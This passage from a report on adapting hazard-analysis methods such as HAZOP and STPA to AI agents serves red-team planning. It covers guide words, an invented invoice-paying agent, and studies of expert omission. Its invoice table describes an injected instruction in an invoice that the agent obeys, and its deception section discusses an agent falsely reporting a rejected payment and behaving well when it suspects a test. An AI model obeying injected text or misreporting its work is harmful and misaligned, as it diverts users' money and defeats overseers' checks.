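| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| The car's own hood in view | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 |
| Lens distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 |
| Dirt, rain or reflections on the windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 |
| Unusual versions of familiar objects | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 |
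| Unusual road surface | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Objects hiding each other | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 |
| Fog, rain or snow | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

Bad exposure and the hood severely lowered the model's scores. For eight of the ten clusters, the model scored lower on images with a lot of the hazard than on images with none, but it scored higher on images with a very unusual road surface or many hidden objects. The impact scores don't show this because the formula compares the worse of two scores with the better of two, so it usually gives a positive number even for a harmless hazard. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since the group had only 141 images to divide among the three grades.

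The low impact of fog, rain and snow is probably misleading, because this cluster combined fog and heavy rain with light snowfall. The group noticed this and planned to split the cluster. Anyone who groups hazards before turning them into seeds faces the same risk, because averaging mild and severe versions of a hazard can hide the effect of the severe ones.

WildDash also has 15 images that the software should decline to interpret, such as an aquarium and a close-up of an anthill. Tests for agents should also include cases where the right response is to do nothing or ask someone.

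These results are good evidence that hazards from a guide-word study make vision software perform worse, at least for some kinds of hazard. They do not show that the guide words did better than an unguided search would have, because the studies compared the hazards with whole images, random patches, random images and easy images, which are all weak baselines. None of the studies ran an automated search on the same images, with an error score but no list of hazards, and counted how many kinds of failure it found.

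The 2017 survey considers a simple version of this, taking the images with the highest error. Zendel and co-authors thought this could reveal hazards without anyone having to inspect every image, but warned that it would favour whatever the error score measures and repeat problems already common in the dataset. They didn't test this prediction, but it is a reasonable worry, and it also applies to a search that keeps finding double payments.

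The group has since begun to combine the two approaches by training classifiers to recognise some of the hazards in raw video. The classifiers can pick out promising images for the second version of WildDash, which has more than 5,000 scenes. The original list has also grown to 1,470 entries.

### HILLS and learned components

The vision experts treated the algorithm as a single node, whereas *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) examines its internal parts. The paper's method, HILLS, is for machines with a learned component, meaning a part that engineers train on data instead of programming step by step. The paper applies it to an underwater vehicle that finds its dock using a camera and a model that recognises objects.

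HILLS applies guide words at three levels. At the system level, the nodes are functions such as sending images from the camera to the model. With "no" data from the camera, the vehicle may drift into an unsafe area. At the lifecycle level, the nodes are steps in making the model, such as collecting data and labelling it. Someone may mislabel images, which makes the model less accurate. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard, because a wrong label hurts nobody until the vehicle acts on it. At the innermost level, the nodes are layers of the model or blocks of layers. For example, a block may have too few layers to detect features precisely.

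The method adds the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data an outside attacker has altered). Applying "perturbed" to data collection identifies data poisoning as a hazard, in which someone contaminates a model's training data.

The lifecycle level looks like the most useful addition for AI agents. A team could treat an agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions as nodes. The guide word "part of" could then lead them to a tool description that explains how to make a payment but doesn't mention that a payment can still go through after a timeout.

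The innermost level looks less useful. HAZOP compares behavior with a design intent, and nobody can say what a particular layer of a large language model is supposed to do. "Wrong" feature extraction then means little more than that the model made a mistake. Qi and colleagues allow analysts to skip this level if they can deal with every hazard at the levels above.

The HILLS paper also acknowledges that choosing guide words is subjective. This is a particular problem for HILLS because it connects hazards at different levels by matching their guide words. If one expert writes "invalid" and another writes "wrong" for the same cause, the connection may be lost. The paper doesn't compare HILLS with an ordinary HAZOP of the vehicle, so it's unclear how many important hazards would be missed without the extra levels.

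### People, models and tools

Agents also depend on the people who give them tasks, approve their actions and check their work. Researchers who study this dependence have mostly used STPA. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote a table of AI-related prompts for analysts to use as "guidewords" during an STPA study. They started from a simple loop in which a person sends commands to a system containing an AI and gets information back, then looked for ways the AI could make each part of the loop fail.

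Many of the resulting prompts are about the person. The person may be too slow to respond to an AI that works much faster. They may underestimate the AI and rely on safeguards designed for a weaker one, or overestimate it and give it work it can't do. They may know they should switch it off but depend on it too much to do so. Or they may relax a rule because there hasn't been an accident yet.

These prompts are much more specific than "late" or "other than", so an analyst who knows little about AI can do more with them. But they cover only what someone thought of when writing the table. In this respect the table is closer to a SWIFT checklist than to HAZOP's guide words, which an analyst can apply to things nobody has considered.

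Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary agent that looks for bomb threats in chat messages, and found that many of its rows applied. They didn't compare it with another method, but they cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to a coding agent and found that it can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One hazard it identifies is that someone orders the agent to stop, but too late. This can happen without any part of the system breaking, because the person may have noticed the problem in time but had to wait for a decision, or the warning may have been slow to reach them.

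A HAZOP team could find the same hazard by applying "late" to the order to stop, but only if that order were one of its nodes. STPA makes this more likely because analysts draw the people and their commands before looking for unsafe commands.

The study also used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which examines how normal variations in several activities can combine to cause an accident. In one scenario, the company upgrades its model but keeps checks tuned for the old one. In another, a human reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside its code and ends up checking whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is correct. These scenarios are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and haven't confirmed that they occur.

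They considered HAZOP but rejected it because it assumes "well-defined process nodes with clear design intent" rather than an adversary. This objection is fair for an agent that does open-ended research, but weaker for one that carries out a routine business task, where the company can say quite precisely what should happen at each step.

### A constructed example: an agent that pays invoices

The agent and table below are invented to show how a team might use guide words. A small company has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices in a mailbox and pays them through a bank. The company wants the agent to pay each invoice once, after the finance manager approves it, to the right account and by the due date, and then to report its payments accurately.

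| Node | Attribute | Guide word | Deviation | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Scope | More | The user asks for this week's invoices, and the agent pays every open one | The company runs short of cash |
| Request | Scope | Part of | The agent overlooks the words "except the one we're disputing" | The company pays a bill it may not owe |
| Reading mail | Messages | Less | The mail tool returns only the first 50 messages | Some suppliers don't get paid |
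| Reading mail | Content | As well as | An invoice also contains an instruction, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user | An outsider decides where the money goes |
| Reading mail | Document type | Other than | The agent takes a reminder for a new invoice | The company pays twice |
| Choosing payee and amount | Payee | Other than | The agent picks another supplier with a similar name | The wrong company gets the money |
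| Choosing payee and amount | Amount | More | The agent ignores a decimal comma and reads 1250,00 as 125,000 | The company pays 100 times too much |
| Choosing payee and amount | Direction | Reverse | The agent pays a credit note, which records money that the supplier owes the company | The company pays money it should have received |
| Payment call | Confirmation | No | The payment goes through, but the call times out and the agent retries | The company pays twice |
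| Payment call | Timing | Late | The call times out, the agent finds no payment and retries, and then both payments go through | The company pays twice |
| Payment call | Timing | Before | The agent pays before the manager approves | The company pays a bill that the manager would have rejected |
| Memory | Payment record | No | The agent's session ends before it records a payment | The next session pays again |
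| Memory | Account details | Late | The supplier has changed banks, but the agent still has the old account number | The payment fails or goes astray |
| Report | Payment status | Other than | The bank rejects a payment, and the agent reports that it went through | The supplier goes unpaid and the company doesn't know |

The table's 12 attributes and the 11 standard guide words make 132 possible pairs, of which these 14 rows are a selection. A team would discard many of the other pairs as meaningless, such as "reverse" document type. It would keep some that describe less damaging failures, such as paying a bill three weeks early.

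Guide words are most useful here for the payment call. The agent first gets a timeout whether the confirmation is missing or the payment is late, so someone writing seeds from memory could easily treat the two as one problem. In Li's RetryBench experiments, however, frontier models rarely produced a duplicate when the confirmation was missing but often did when the payment was late. A team that considers "no" and "late" separately has a good chance of writing a seed for each. The "late" row is easy to fill in after reading Li's results, but a team that hadn't read them might have written "late payment" and thought only of a late fee.

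Four of the rows end with the company paying twice, but they are separate hazards because they have different causes and need different fixes. For example, reusing an idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment when the agent retries, but not when the agent mistakes a reminder for a new invoice, because it then creates a new payment with a new key.

Other rows depend heavily on what the team knows. "Reverse" suggests a payment in the wrong direction, but only someone who has come across credit notes will see how an agent could make such a payment. A software engineer might cross out this row, which an accountant could probably fill in within seconds.

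The table omits the finance manager because none of the six nodes is a person. The manager might approve forty payments in a minute, or read the agent's summary instead of the invoices, like the code reviewer in Carlucci and colleagues' study. The agent could then wait for approval every time, as the company intended, and still pay a bill it shouldn't. A HAZOP team could make the approval a seventh node, but no guide word would prompt the team to do so.

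### Intent, combinations and deception

Guide words describe what goes wrong but not whether anyone intended it. For example, "as well as" leads the team to consider an invoice that also contains an instruction. The same row covers both a supplier who has changed banks and a thief impersonating that supplier. The company should follow up the supplier's message and reject the thief's, so a test has to specify who sent it.

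An attacker also chooses the circumstances. A HAZOP team can reasonably accept a safeguard that fails once in a thousand times if the deviation is itself rare, but an attacker who can send a thousand invoices can make that rare failure happen. A HAZOP record can also omit important details. In Lia and Dipta's experiments, an injected instruction did far more damage in a text message than in an email, but the invoice table would have one row for both.

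Qi and colleagues' guide word "perturbed" prompts a team to consider an attacker at every node, but it doesn't help them work out what the attacker wants or would try next. Barrett and colleagues' table of STPA prompts doesn't help with this either, and its scope excludes malicious people. For hazards involving an attacker, a guide-word study can identify where the attacker might get in, and an automated search then has to find which attacks work.

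Combinations are also difficult, because a team that considers one deviation at a time can approve two that are harmful together. Suppose that the bank's list of recent payments is sometimes a few minutes out of date. A HAZOP team would probably call this harmless, because the bank also confirms each payment directly. The team may call "no confirmation" harmless as well, because the agent can check the list before it retries. Each deviation disables the safeguard against the other, so if both happen at once, the agent pays twice.

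The vision studies had the same gap. In the 2017 survey, the analysts preferred images with only one hazard because these made it easier to tell why an algorithm had failed, but this leaves out scenes that combine hazards, such as a dirty lens in low sun. Software could help test such combinations. The 14 rows of the invoice table make 91 pairs, which is a lot to discuss in meetings but few for an automated search to try.

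Deception by the agent is the hardest of the three. An analyst applying "other than" can easily think of a false report, such as the one about the rejected payment. An agent might write that report because it misread the bank's error message or because its training rewarded it for reporting success, and the row in the table is the same in both cases.

The difference matters for testing because an agent that misreads error messages will also misread them in a test, while an agent that deceives people may behave well when it suspects a test. Barrett and colleagues include this possibility among their prompts. HAZOP doesn't account for it, because physical equipment such as a pipe behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Carlucci and colleagues point out a similar limit in FRAM, which assumes that people and systems are doing their best and aren't working against the checks. A team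 can still turn the false report into a test and have the judge compare the report with the bank's ledger. But if the agent reports the failure honestly, that is weaker evidence than a pipe passing a leak test, because the agent may have suspected it was being tested.

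## What experts leave out, and elicitation procedures that reduce the omissions

A guide word produces a hazard only if somebody on the team can think of a specific failure that fits it. Even a list that experts have checked can have large gaps. Psychologists began testing how complete such lists are in the 1970s, and found that experts did better than students but still missed a lot.

### The car that won't start

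In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how well people notice gaps in a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. The failure was a car that won't start and delays a trip by at least a minute. The tree had six main branches and a seventh called "all other problems".

College students estimated how many of every 100 such delays each branch causes. One group saw the full tree, and two groups saw trees with three branches missing. The instructions warned every group that the main branches probably didn't cover everything. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give these averages, in delays per 100:

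| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Three branches missing (29 students) | The other three missing (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | Missing |
| Starting system | 19.5 | Missing | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | Missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | Missing | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | Missing |
| Mischief | 5.1 | Missing | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
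| What "all other" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

If the students had noticed that causes were missing, they would have counted them under "all other problems". In the first pruned tree, the missing branches accounted for 39 of every 100 delays, but "all other problems" rose by only 6.2, or 16% of the missing share. In the second, it rose by 28% of the missing share. The students attributed the rest to the branches still shown.

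A repeat of the study used professional car mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned one. The figure for "all other" was 6.0 with the full tree and 21.5 with the pruned one, when it should have risen to 44.1.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students to what was missing from the tree. That seems a bit harsh, because the mechanics recovered 41% of what was missing, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree, although the groups of mechanics were small. Still, the mechanics repair starters and ignition systems for a living, and their estimates left out more than half of what was missing.

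A follow-up study with the same trees found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail. So a short list of hazards could both hide other hazards and make the system look safer.

The experiments show that people are bad at noticing gaps in a list they are given, which is a narrower problem than not knowing what belongs there. Participants did not have to name a missing branch, and a mechanic asked "What else stops a car from starting?" would surely have mentioned the ignition. If a company shows its accountant forty seeds and asks whether they look complete, the accountant will probably say yes. The company would learn more by asking the accountant to write a list before seeing the seeds.

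### Why people don't notice

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same error in experienced hospitality managers in 1988. The error shrank when the managers had to generate further causes themselves. This suggests that the error comes from *availability*: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and "all other problems" brings few to mind.

Two other explanations were possible. People might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Or they might be unsure where a cause belongs and, for example, count a bad cable between the battery and the starter under "battery" when the starting branch is missing. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied the credibility of the story behind the tree, and separately observed which causes people could generate and how people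 sorted them. Availability caused much of the error, ambiguous categories sometimes added to it, and the credibility of the tree contributed nothing.

People need help remembering what the list leaves out, because the credibility result shows that misplaced trust isn't the cause of the problem. A warning that the list came from an unreliable source probably wouldn't fix it.

Availability also explains which hazards people remember. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people estimated how many Americans die of each of 41 causes. They thought homicide killed more people than diabetes, although diabetes killed about twice as many. Two newspapers the researchers examined had printed 528 articles about homicide and one about diabetes. People's estimates closely followed the number of deaths reported in the papers, even after allowing for the true numbers. The papers may have shaped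 people's beliefs or catered to them, but either way, dramatic causes of death were easier to recall. An engineer who writes seeds from memory will likewise find it easier to think of an agent that paid a thief than one that left a small supplier unpaid for a month.

In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a pruned tree, but they still didn't fully correct for the missing branches.

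In the second experiment, people who generated many causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who generated few. They seem to have taken the difficulty of generating many causes as a sign that few were left. This appears to contradict Dubé-Rioux and Russo's 1988 study, in which generating causes helped. The later experiments may explain the difference. People with little knowledge were swayed by how hard the recall felt, while people with more knowledge relied on what they had recalled, and the managers in the 1988 study were experienced. So a facilitator should ask people for more hazards and keep the answers, but give little weight to their saying they have run out.

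### How a vivid hazard crowds out the rest

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give a mathematical account of how people neglect "everything else". Suppose a company has paid an invoice twice, and there are four possible causes, A to D. Someone judges how likely A is. The evidence for each cause has a strength *s*, and the judged probability is

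$$P(A)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+w\,[s(B)+s(C)+s(D)]}$$

Here *w* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how fully the person considers the alternatives when they appear only as "something other than A". If the evidence for all four causes is equally strong and *w* is 1, each gets a probability of 25%. If *w* is 0.5 and the person judges the causes one at a time, each gets 40%, and the four add up to 160% instead of 100%.

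Koehler and colleagues tested this on 115 students and staff at Stanford University, who estimated the probability of each of four possible majors from a course a student had taken. For all but seven people, the four probabilities added up to more than 100%. The total was higher when the course fitted all four majors well, as statistics did, than when it fitted them badly, as physics did. Koehler and colleagues infer that *w* falls as the evidence for A gets stronger.

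By this account, a team that has just had an outage will neglect other hazards more than it would have before, because the outage is strong evidence for one hazard.

People judge "everything else" to be more likely when it is split into named parts. Koehler and colleagues suggest that the names can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make familiar ones more noticeable. Guide words plausibly work the same way, by turning "something else goes wrong with the payment" into no payment, a late payment and a payment in the wrong direction. But these experiments measured probability judgments, while a guide word has to make people think of a hazard that no one has named yet.

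People also stay close to the examples they start with, which psychologists call *anchoring* or *fixation*. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study of people who managed property on flood plains, who seemed to think they needn't worry about losses larger than those from their most recent floods. A file of past incidents could limit a team writing seeds in the same way.

Telling people to think more methodically may not make their ideas more varied. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment in which people listed ten ideas, some of them after being told to reason step by step. Their lists spread into new categories at almost the same rate with the instructions (a slope of 1.035) as without them (1.020). The same instructions did make language models' lists more varied. A guide word could help people more than a general instruction because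 it gives them a direction to think in, but this experiment didn't test that.

### What a meeting costs

A HAZOP study is mostly a series of meetings, and meetings are a poor way to collect ideas. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe, 1987) reviewed 22 earlier experiments that compared a group talking together with the same number of people working alone, whose lists the researchers combined after removing duplicates. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments. There was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of two.

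Diehl and Stroebe then ran experiments to find out why. The largest loss came from having to wait for a turn to speak, though people in a group might also leave the work to others or fear criticism. In one experiment, four people sat in separate rooms, with lights to show when somebody else was talking. Those who had to wait for the others to finish produced roughly half as many ideas as those who could talk whenever they liked. Those who waited presumably forgot ideas or stopped looking for new ones.

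The participants weren't looking for hazards, and a HAZOP meeting also lets people combine what they know. Someone who knows that a pump can stop may need to hear from someone who knows what the chemicals will do in the tank. But people can write their own lists before they meet and use the meeting to work out causes and consequences. CV-HAZOP used roughly this procedure.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports a test in which security professionals each tried to break into the same computer systems. Together they found 49 confirmed vulnerabilities, but no one found more than 13, so even the most productive tester missed nearly three quarters of them. Most participants found the same two vulnerabilities, and most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Keeping only the vulnerabilities that several people found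 would therefore have discarded most of the list.

Dividing the question also helps. In *Process Structuring in Electronic Brainstorming*, Alan Dennis and colleagues (1996) had groups type their ideas into computers. Groups that received the problem in three parts, one after another, produced about 60% more ideas than groups that received it whole. This is probably the closest experimental support for HAZOP's method, though it supports the nodes better than the guide words, because a part of a problem is more like a node such as "the payment call" than a guide word such as "reverse".

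### Listing hazards and estimating their probabilities

The best-known methods for questioning experts are mainly for estimating quantities, such as the chance that a dam will fail. Experts need help with such estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

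RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. One of its first uses was to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American arms production by a given amount. Experts answer a questionnaire privately. A coordinator then sends them all an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and they revise their answers, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds or disagree with somebody important.

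In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", each expert researches the question and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate. The group then sees everyone's estimates and discusses the differences, mainly to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the coordinator averages these.

Roger Cooke's method gives some experts more weight than others. The experts first answer test questions in their field whose true answers the coordinator knows or will soon know. (Users of the method call these "seed questions", but they have nothing to do with the seeds in red-teaming.) In the basic version, the weight of expert *i* is

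$$w_i\propto C_i\times I_i$$

as long as *C* is above a cutoff, and zero otherwise. *C* measures how well the expert's ranges matched the true answers, and *I* is higher when the ranges were narrow. An expert whose ranges are always enormous will usually contain the truth but say little about where it lies.

All three methods combine many answers into one, because each question has a single true answer and the experts' errors partly cancel out. A list of hazards has no such answer to converge on. If one person in eight knows that the bank's list of payments can be out of date, the other seven silences are not evidence against it. So only some of the steps carry over:

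| Step | Purpose in an estimate | Use in a list of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Answer privately first | Stops people from copying each other's errors | Keep it, since people also list more when they don't have to wait |
| Show everyone the answers without names | Reveals evidence that some people lacked | Keep it, but only after the private lists |
| Answer again privately | Lets people correct themselves | Keep it as a request for additions |
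| Average the answers | Cancels out errors | Drop it, because it would remove hazards that only one person knows |
| Weight the experts | Reduces the influence of bad estimators | Drop it, because someone who estimates badly may still know a hazard that nobody else does |

Estimates of a hazard's likelihood and severity become useful later, when a team has more hazards than it can test. With AI agents, the team can postpone many of these estimates. A chemical company can't cause a hundred leaks to see how bad they are, but a team can run an unlikely payment failure a hundred times in a sandbox without moving any money. The team should be slow to drop a hazard just because everyone thinks it's improbable.

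### Instructions for human red-teamers

AI companies have tried structured instructions on people too. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had 225 people conduct 8,360 conversations with a chatbot in January 2024. Software wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling in up to five blanks:

1. The rule that the chatbot should break, such as the one against hate speech.
2. How aggressively to push, from low to high.
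3. The kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information.
4. A topic, which the red-teamer chose.
5. For hate speech and stereotypes, the group of people to target.

As in HAZOP, a fixed scheme produces the combinations, and a person works out what each one means in practice.

To see what the conversations covered, Weidinger and colleagues compared them with conversations from two earlier exercises that had more open instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker convention DEF CON, and with conversations that real users had flagged as bad. They used software to sort up to about 4,000 conversations from each source into twenty clusters by meaning.

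The instructions clearly steered people. The largest STAR clusters were about gender bias, racism and medicine, as intended. The open exercises drifted towards topics such as crime and personal data, which weren't their main targets. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions don't produce broader coverage than structured ones.

Comparing STAR with the Anthropic and DEF CON datasets does not show that structured instructions produce broader coverage. The three largest clusters contained 56% of the STAR conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic and 43% for DEF CON. The comparison is also weak, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge, because it uses datasets from separate exercises instead of an experiment that varied only the instructions.

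All three exercises largely missed the problems that real users flagged. Two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and images, contained 44% of the conversations that users had flagged but only about 1% of the conversations in each red-teaming exercise. Part of the gap arose because STAR concentrated on particular harms and its participants couldn't upload files. But the gap is large, and a scheme with blanks for rules and groups won't lead anyone to test for bad advice about software unless its author includes a blank for it.

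In their interviews, Ren and colleagues found a likely reason for gaps like this, which is that red teams seldom involve users and often start work just before a release. One interviewee's organisation did place users among its professional red-teamers.

STAR also tested whether people are better at attacking a chatbot over stereotypes about their own group. They weren't significantly more successful than outsiders, but they judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. This suggests that a company that asks its accountant for seeds should also ask the accountant to help write the judge's rubric.

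The random combinations also showed that the chatbot's failures depended on race and gender together, which separate tests of each would have missed. This is some evidence for letting software combine the rows of a hazard table.

Weidinger and colleagues limited their instructions to five blanks because people can only keep so much in mind. They warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise when following such instructions, and suggest treating the instructions as starting points in that case.

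Later studies provide more evidence about what red-teamers want than about what works. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from South Korea's regional universities tested language models for prejudice against that group. Most had trouble at first but improved quickly after one success. They said that templates helped them develop an intuition for the task, but they wanted more relevant examples, including prompts that had worked for other participants. Such examples would probably help people get started, but they could also anchor everyone to the same few attacks. Fourteen of the 20 said that 45 minutes wasn't long enough, so a short workshop may not give people enough time to produce seeds.

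*PersonaTeaming* reports a study of 11 practitioners who worked first without AI assistance, then with lists of risk categories and attack styles, and finally with personas, invented characters whose point of view shapes the attack. Because the personas came last, their effect is hard to separate from the effect of practice.

Feffer and colleagues tested the wording of red-teaming instructions on an attacker model instead of on people. A good experiment on people would randomly assign experts to write seeds with or without guide words, give both groups the same time, and count the distinct failures that each group's seeds expose.

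### A procedure for collecting hazards

Until someone runs that experiment, the best available procedure has to combine steps that are backed by different amounts of evidence. Suppose the company with the invoice agent recruits an accountant, a software engineer, a supplier and someone who has worked in a bank's payments department.

1. Everyone privately lists the ways the agent could do harm, before seeing any examples. Brainstorming experiments strongly support working alone as a way to get more ideas, though they counted ideas in general and not hazards. Including a supplier has weaker support, from interviews and from the gap between STAR and users' complaints.
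2. Everyone goes through the nodes with the guide words, still alone, and adds to their list. Experiments support dividing the task into parts. The guide words themselves have only indirect support, from studies such as Guiochet's comparison with a workshop.
3. Everyone reads the company's incident records and adds what they had missed. No experiment cited here tests this step or its place in the order. The reason to do it third is that people who start with last year's outage may stay close to it, as the flood-plain managers did.
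4. A coordinator pools the lists, merges exact duplicates and keeps every hazard that only one person named. The brainstorming experiments support this directly, because they counted ideas in the same way, and the security test shows how much a team could lose by requiring agreement. The group then meets to discuss causes and consequences.
5. Everyone privately names categories of hazard that the pooled list lacks, and then hazards within each category. The fault-tree experiments give good reason to ask for additions instead of asking whether the list is complete. Dubé-Rioux and Russo's result supports generating more causes, but they measured better estimates, not longer lists.

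The last step is the hardest, since people have to think of something that nothing in front of them suggests. Slovic and colleagues list six ways in which experts have overlooked or misjudged paths to disaster. Nobody has tested the list as a prompt, but the people collecting hazards could use it once they have written down their own categories:

| What experts got wrong | Example | A question about the invoice agent |
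|---|---|---|
| Human error | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems | Could the manager approve the wrong invoice? |
| Too much confidence in current knowledge | Farmers used the pesticide DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects | What does everyone assume about the bank without having checked? |
| How the whole system works together | Designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls | Could a full mailbox keep the agent from seeing the bank's warnings? |
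| Slow, cumulative harm | People took a long time to discover the effects of acid rain | Could small overpayments continue for a year before anyone notices? |
| How people respond to a safeguard | Dams and levees encouraged people to build on flood plains | Will the manager stop reading invoices because the agent checks them? |
| One cause that disables several safeguards | A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems | Do the agent and the auditor both rely on the same payment record? |

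## How far two hazard teams agree, and how many hazards both miss

A company could follow this procedure carefully and still not know how many hazards its team missed. One way to find out is to have a second team study the same system. If the two teams find few of the same hazards, both have probably missed a lot.

### Two workshops at one clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues made this comparison at a London service where pharmacists look after patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients come in every six to eight weeks for a blood test, and the pharmacist then sets the next dose.

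Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used a hazard analysis method before. The same facilitators led both workshops on the same day, and both teams worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One team used SWIFT for two hours and listed 61 risks. The other used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours, including lunch, and listed 72.

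| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Full match on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

The two columns differ because one risk on either list sometimes corresponds to two on the other. One partial match pairs "unaware of patient transport needs" on the SWIFT list with a failure to identify any special requirements on the FMEA list.

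Agreement depended heavily on the task. For getting the blood test result, each team listed five risks, and four of them matched. For scheduling appointments, the SWIFT team listed five risks and the FMEA team listed 13, and none fully matched.

The teams didn't agree any better about the serious risks. The FMEA team gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk of losing track of patients who miss an appointment.

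The FMEA team had three times as long and used a different method, which could explain some of the disagreement. But two teams that used the same method agreed about as little as the teams at the clinic. In 2009, teams at two hospitals in the same English NHS trust each did an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They divided the process into the same five steps and listed 50 possible failures each, but only 17 failures were on both lists, so each team found about a third of what the other found.

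Teams can also disagree about which hazards matter most. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis* compares two hospitals that use the same radiotherapy technique on the same equipment, and only six failures were in both hospitals' top 20. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares seven teams that analysed the same ammonia storage plant with a mixture of methods, including HAZOP and SWIFT. The teams that estimated probabilities mostly ranked the accidents similarly, though their estimates differed greatly. Ranking the accidents without probabilities could lead to completely different conclusions.

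HAZOP's fixed guide words might make two teams agree more than this, but the clinic's SWIFT workshop was already quite similar to a HAZOP. The facilitators went through the diagram step by step and asked what would happen if the clinic departed from normal practice, for example if nobody obtained the list of patients.

### What both workshops missed

Potts and colleagues also knew about problems from earlier work at the service, including staff interviews and investigations of past incidents. Both workshops largely missed several of these:

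- poor communication with family doctors and other services
- the choice and checking of the machines that test the blood
- the suitability of the rooms
- hygiene and needle injuries
- differences between the electronic record and the paper record that patients carry

Potts and colleagues mainly blame the diagram. It covered only the work the service directly controlled, whereas the incident investigations and interviews suggested that the most serious risks arise when patients move between services. The diagram also showed the work as a series of tasks, so it had no obvious place for a faulty machine or an unsuitable room. The FMEA team raised the question of whether patients understand their treatment, but set it aside because it didn't fit the structure.

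The boundary can't explain every hazard both teams missed, because taking blood is part of the clinic's own work and neither team mentioned needles. Still, two teams that study the invoice agent from the same diagram could easily both miss hazards that lie outside it. If the diagram starts when an invoice reaches the mailbox, both may overlook how the company checks new suppliers.

### Estimating how many hazards neither team found

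Biologists have a method called capture-recapture for estimating how many animals live in an area without counting them all. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, explain how it works and apply it to software defects. Someone catches *n*₁ animals, marks them and lets them go. Later, they catch *n*₂ animals and find that *m* of these have a mark. If the marked animals have mixed with the rest, the share with a mark should be about the same in the second catch as in the whole population *N*:

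$$\frac{m}{n_2}\approx\frac{n_1}{N}\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\approx\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

For hazards, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two teams' lists, and *m* is the number of hazards on both lists. If the second team found a third of the first team's hazards, it probably found about a third of all the hazards.

This formula tends to give too high a number when the samples are small. An unusually small overlap raises the estimate more than an unusually large one lowers it, and with no overlap the estimate is infinite. Potts and colleagues therefore used a version by the statistician D. G. Chapman:

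$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1$$

A small example shows why adding the ones helps. Suppose four hazards exist and each team finds two of them at random. The teams will share no hazards one time in six, one hazard four times in six, and both hazards one time in six. Chapman's formula estimates 8, 3.5 and 2 hazards in these cases, and the average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is exactly 4.

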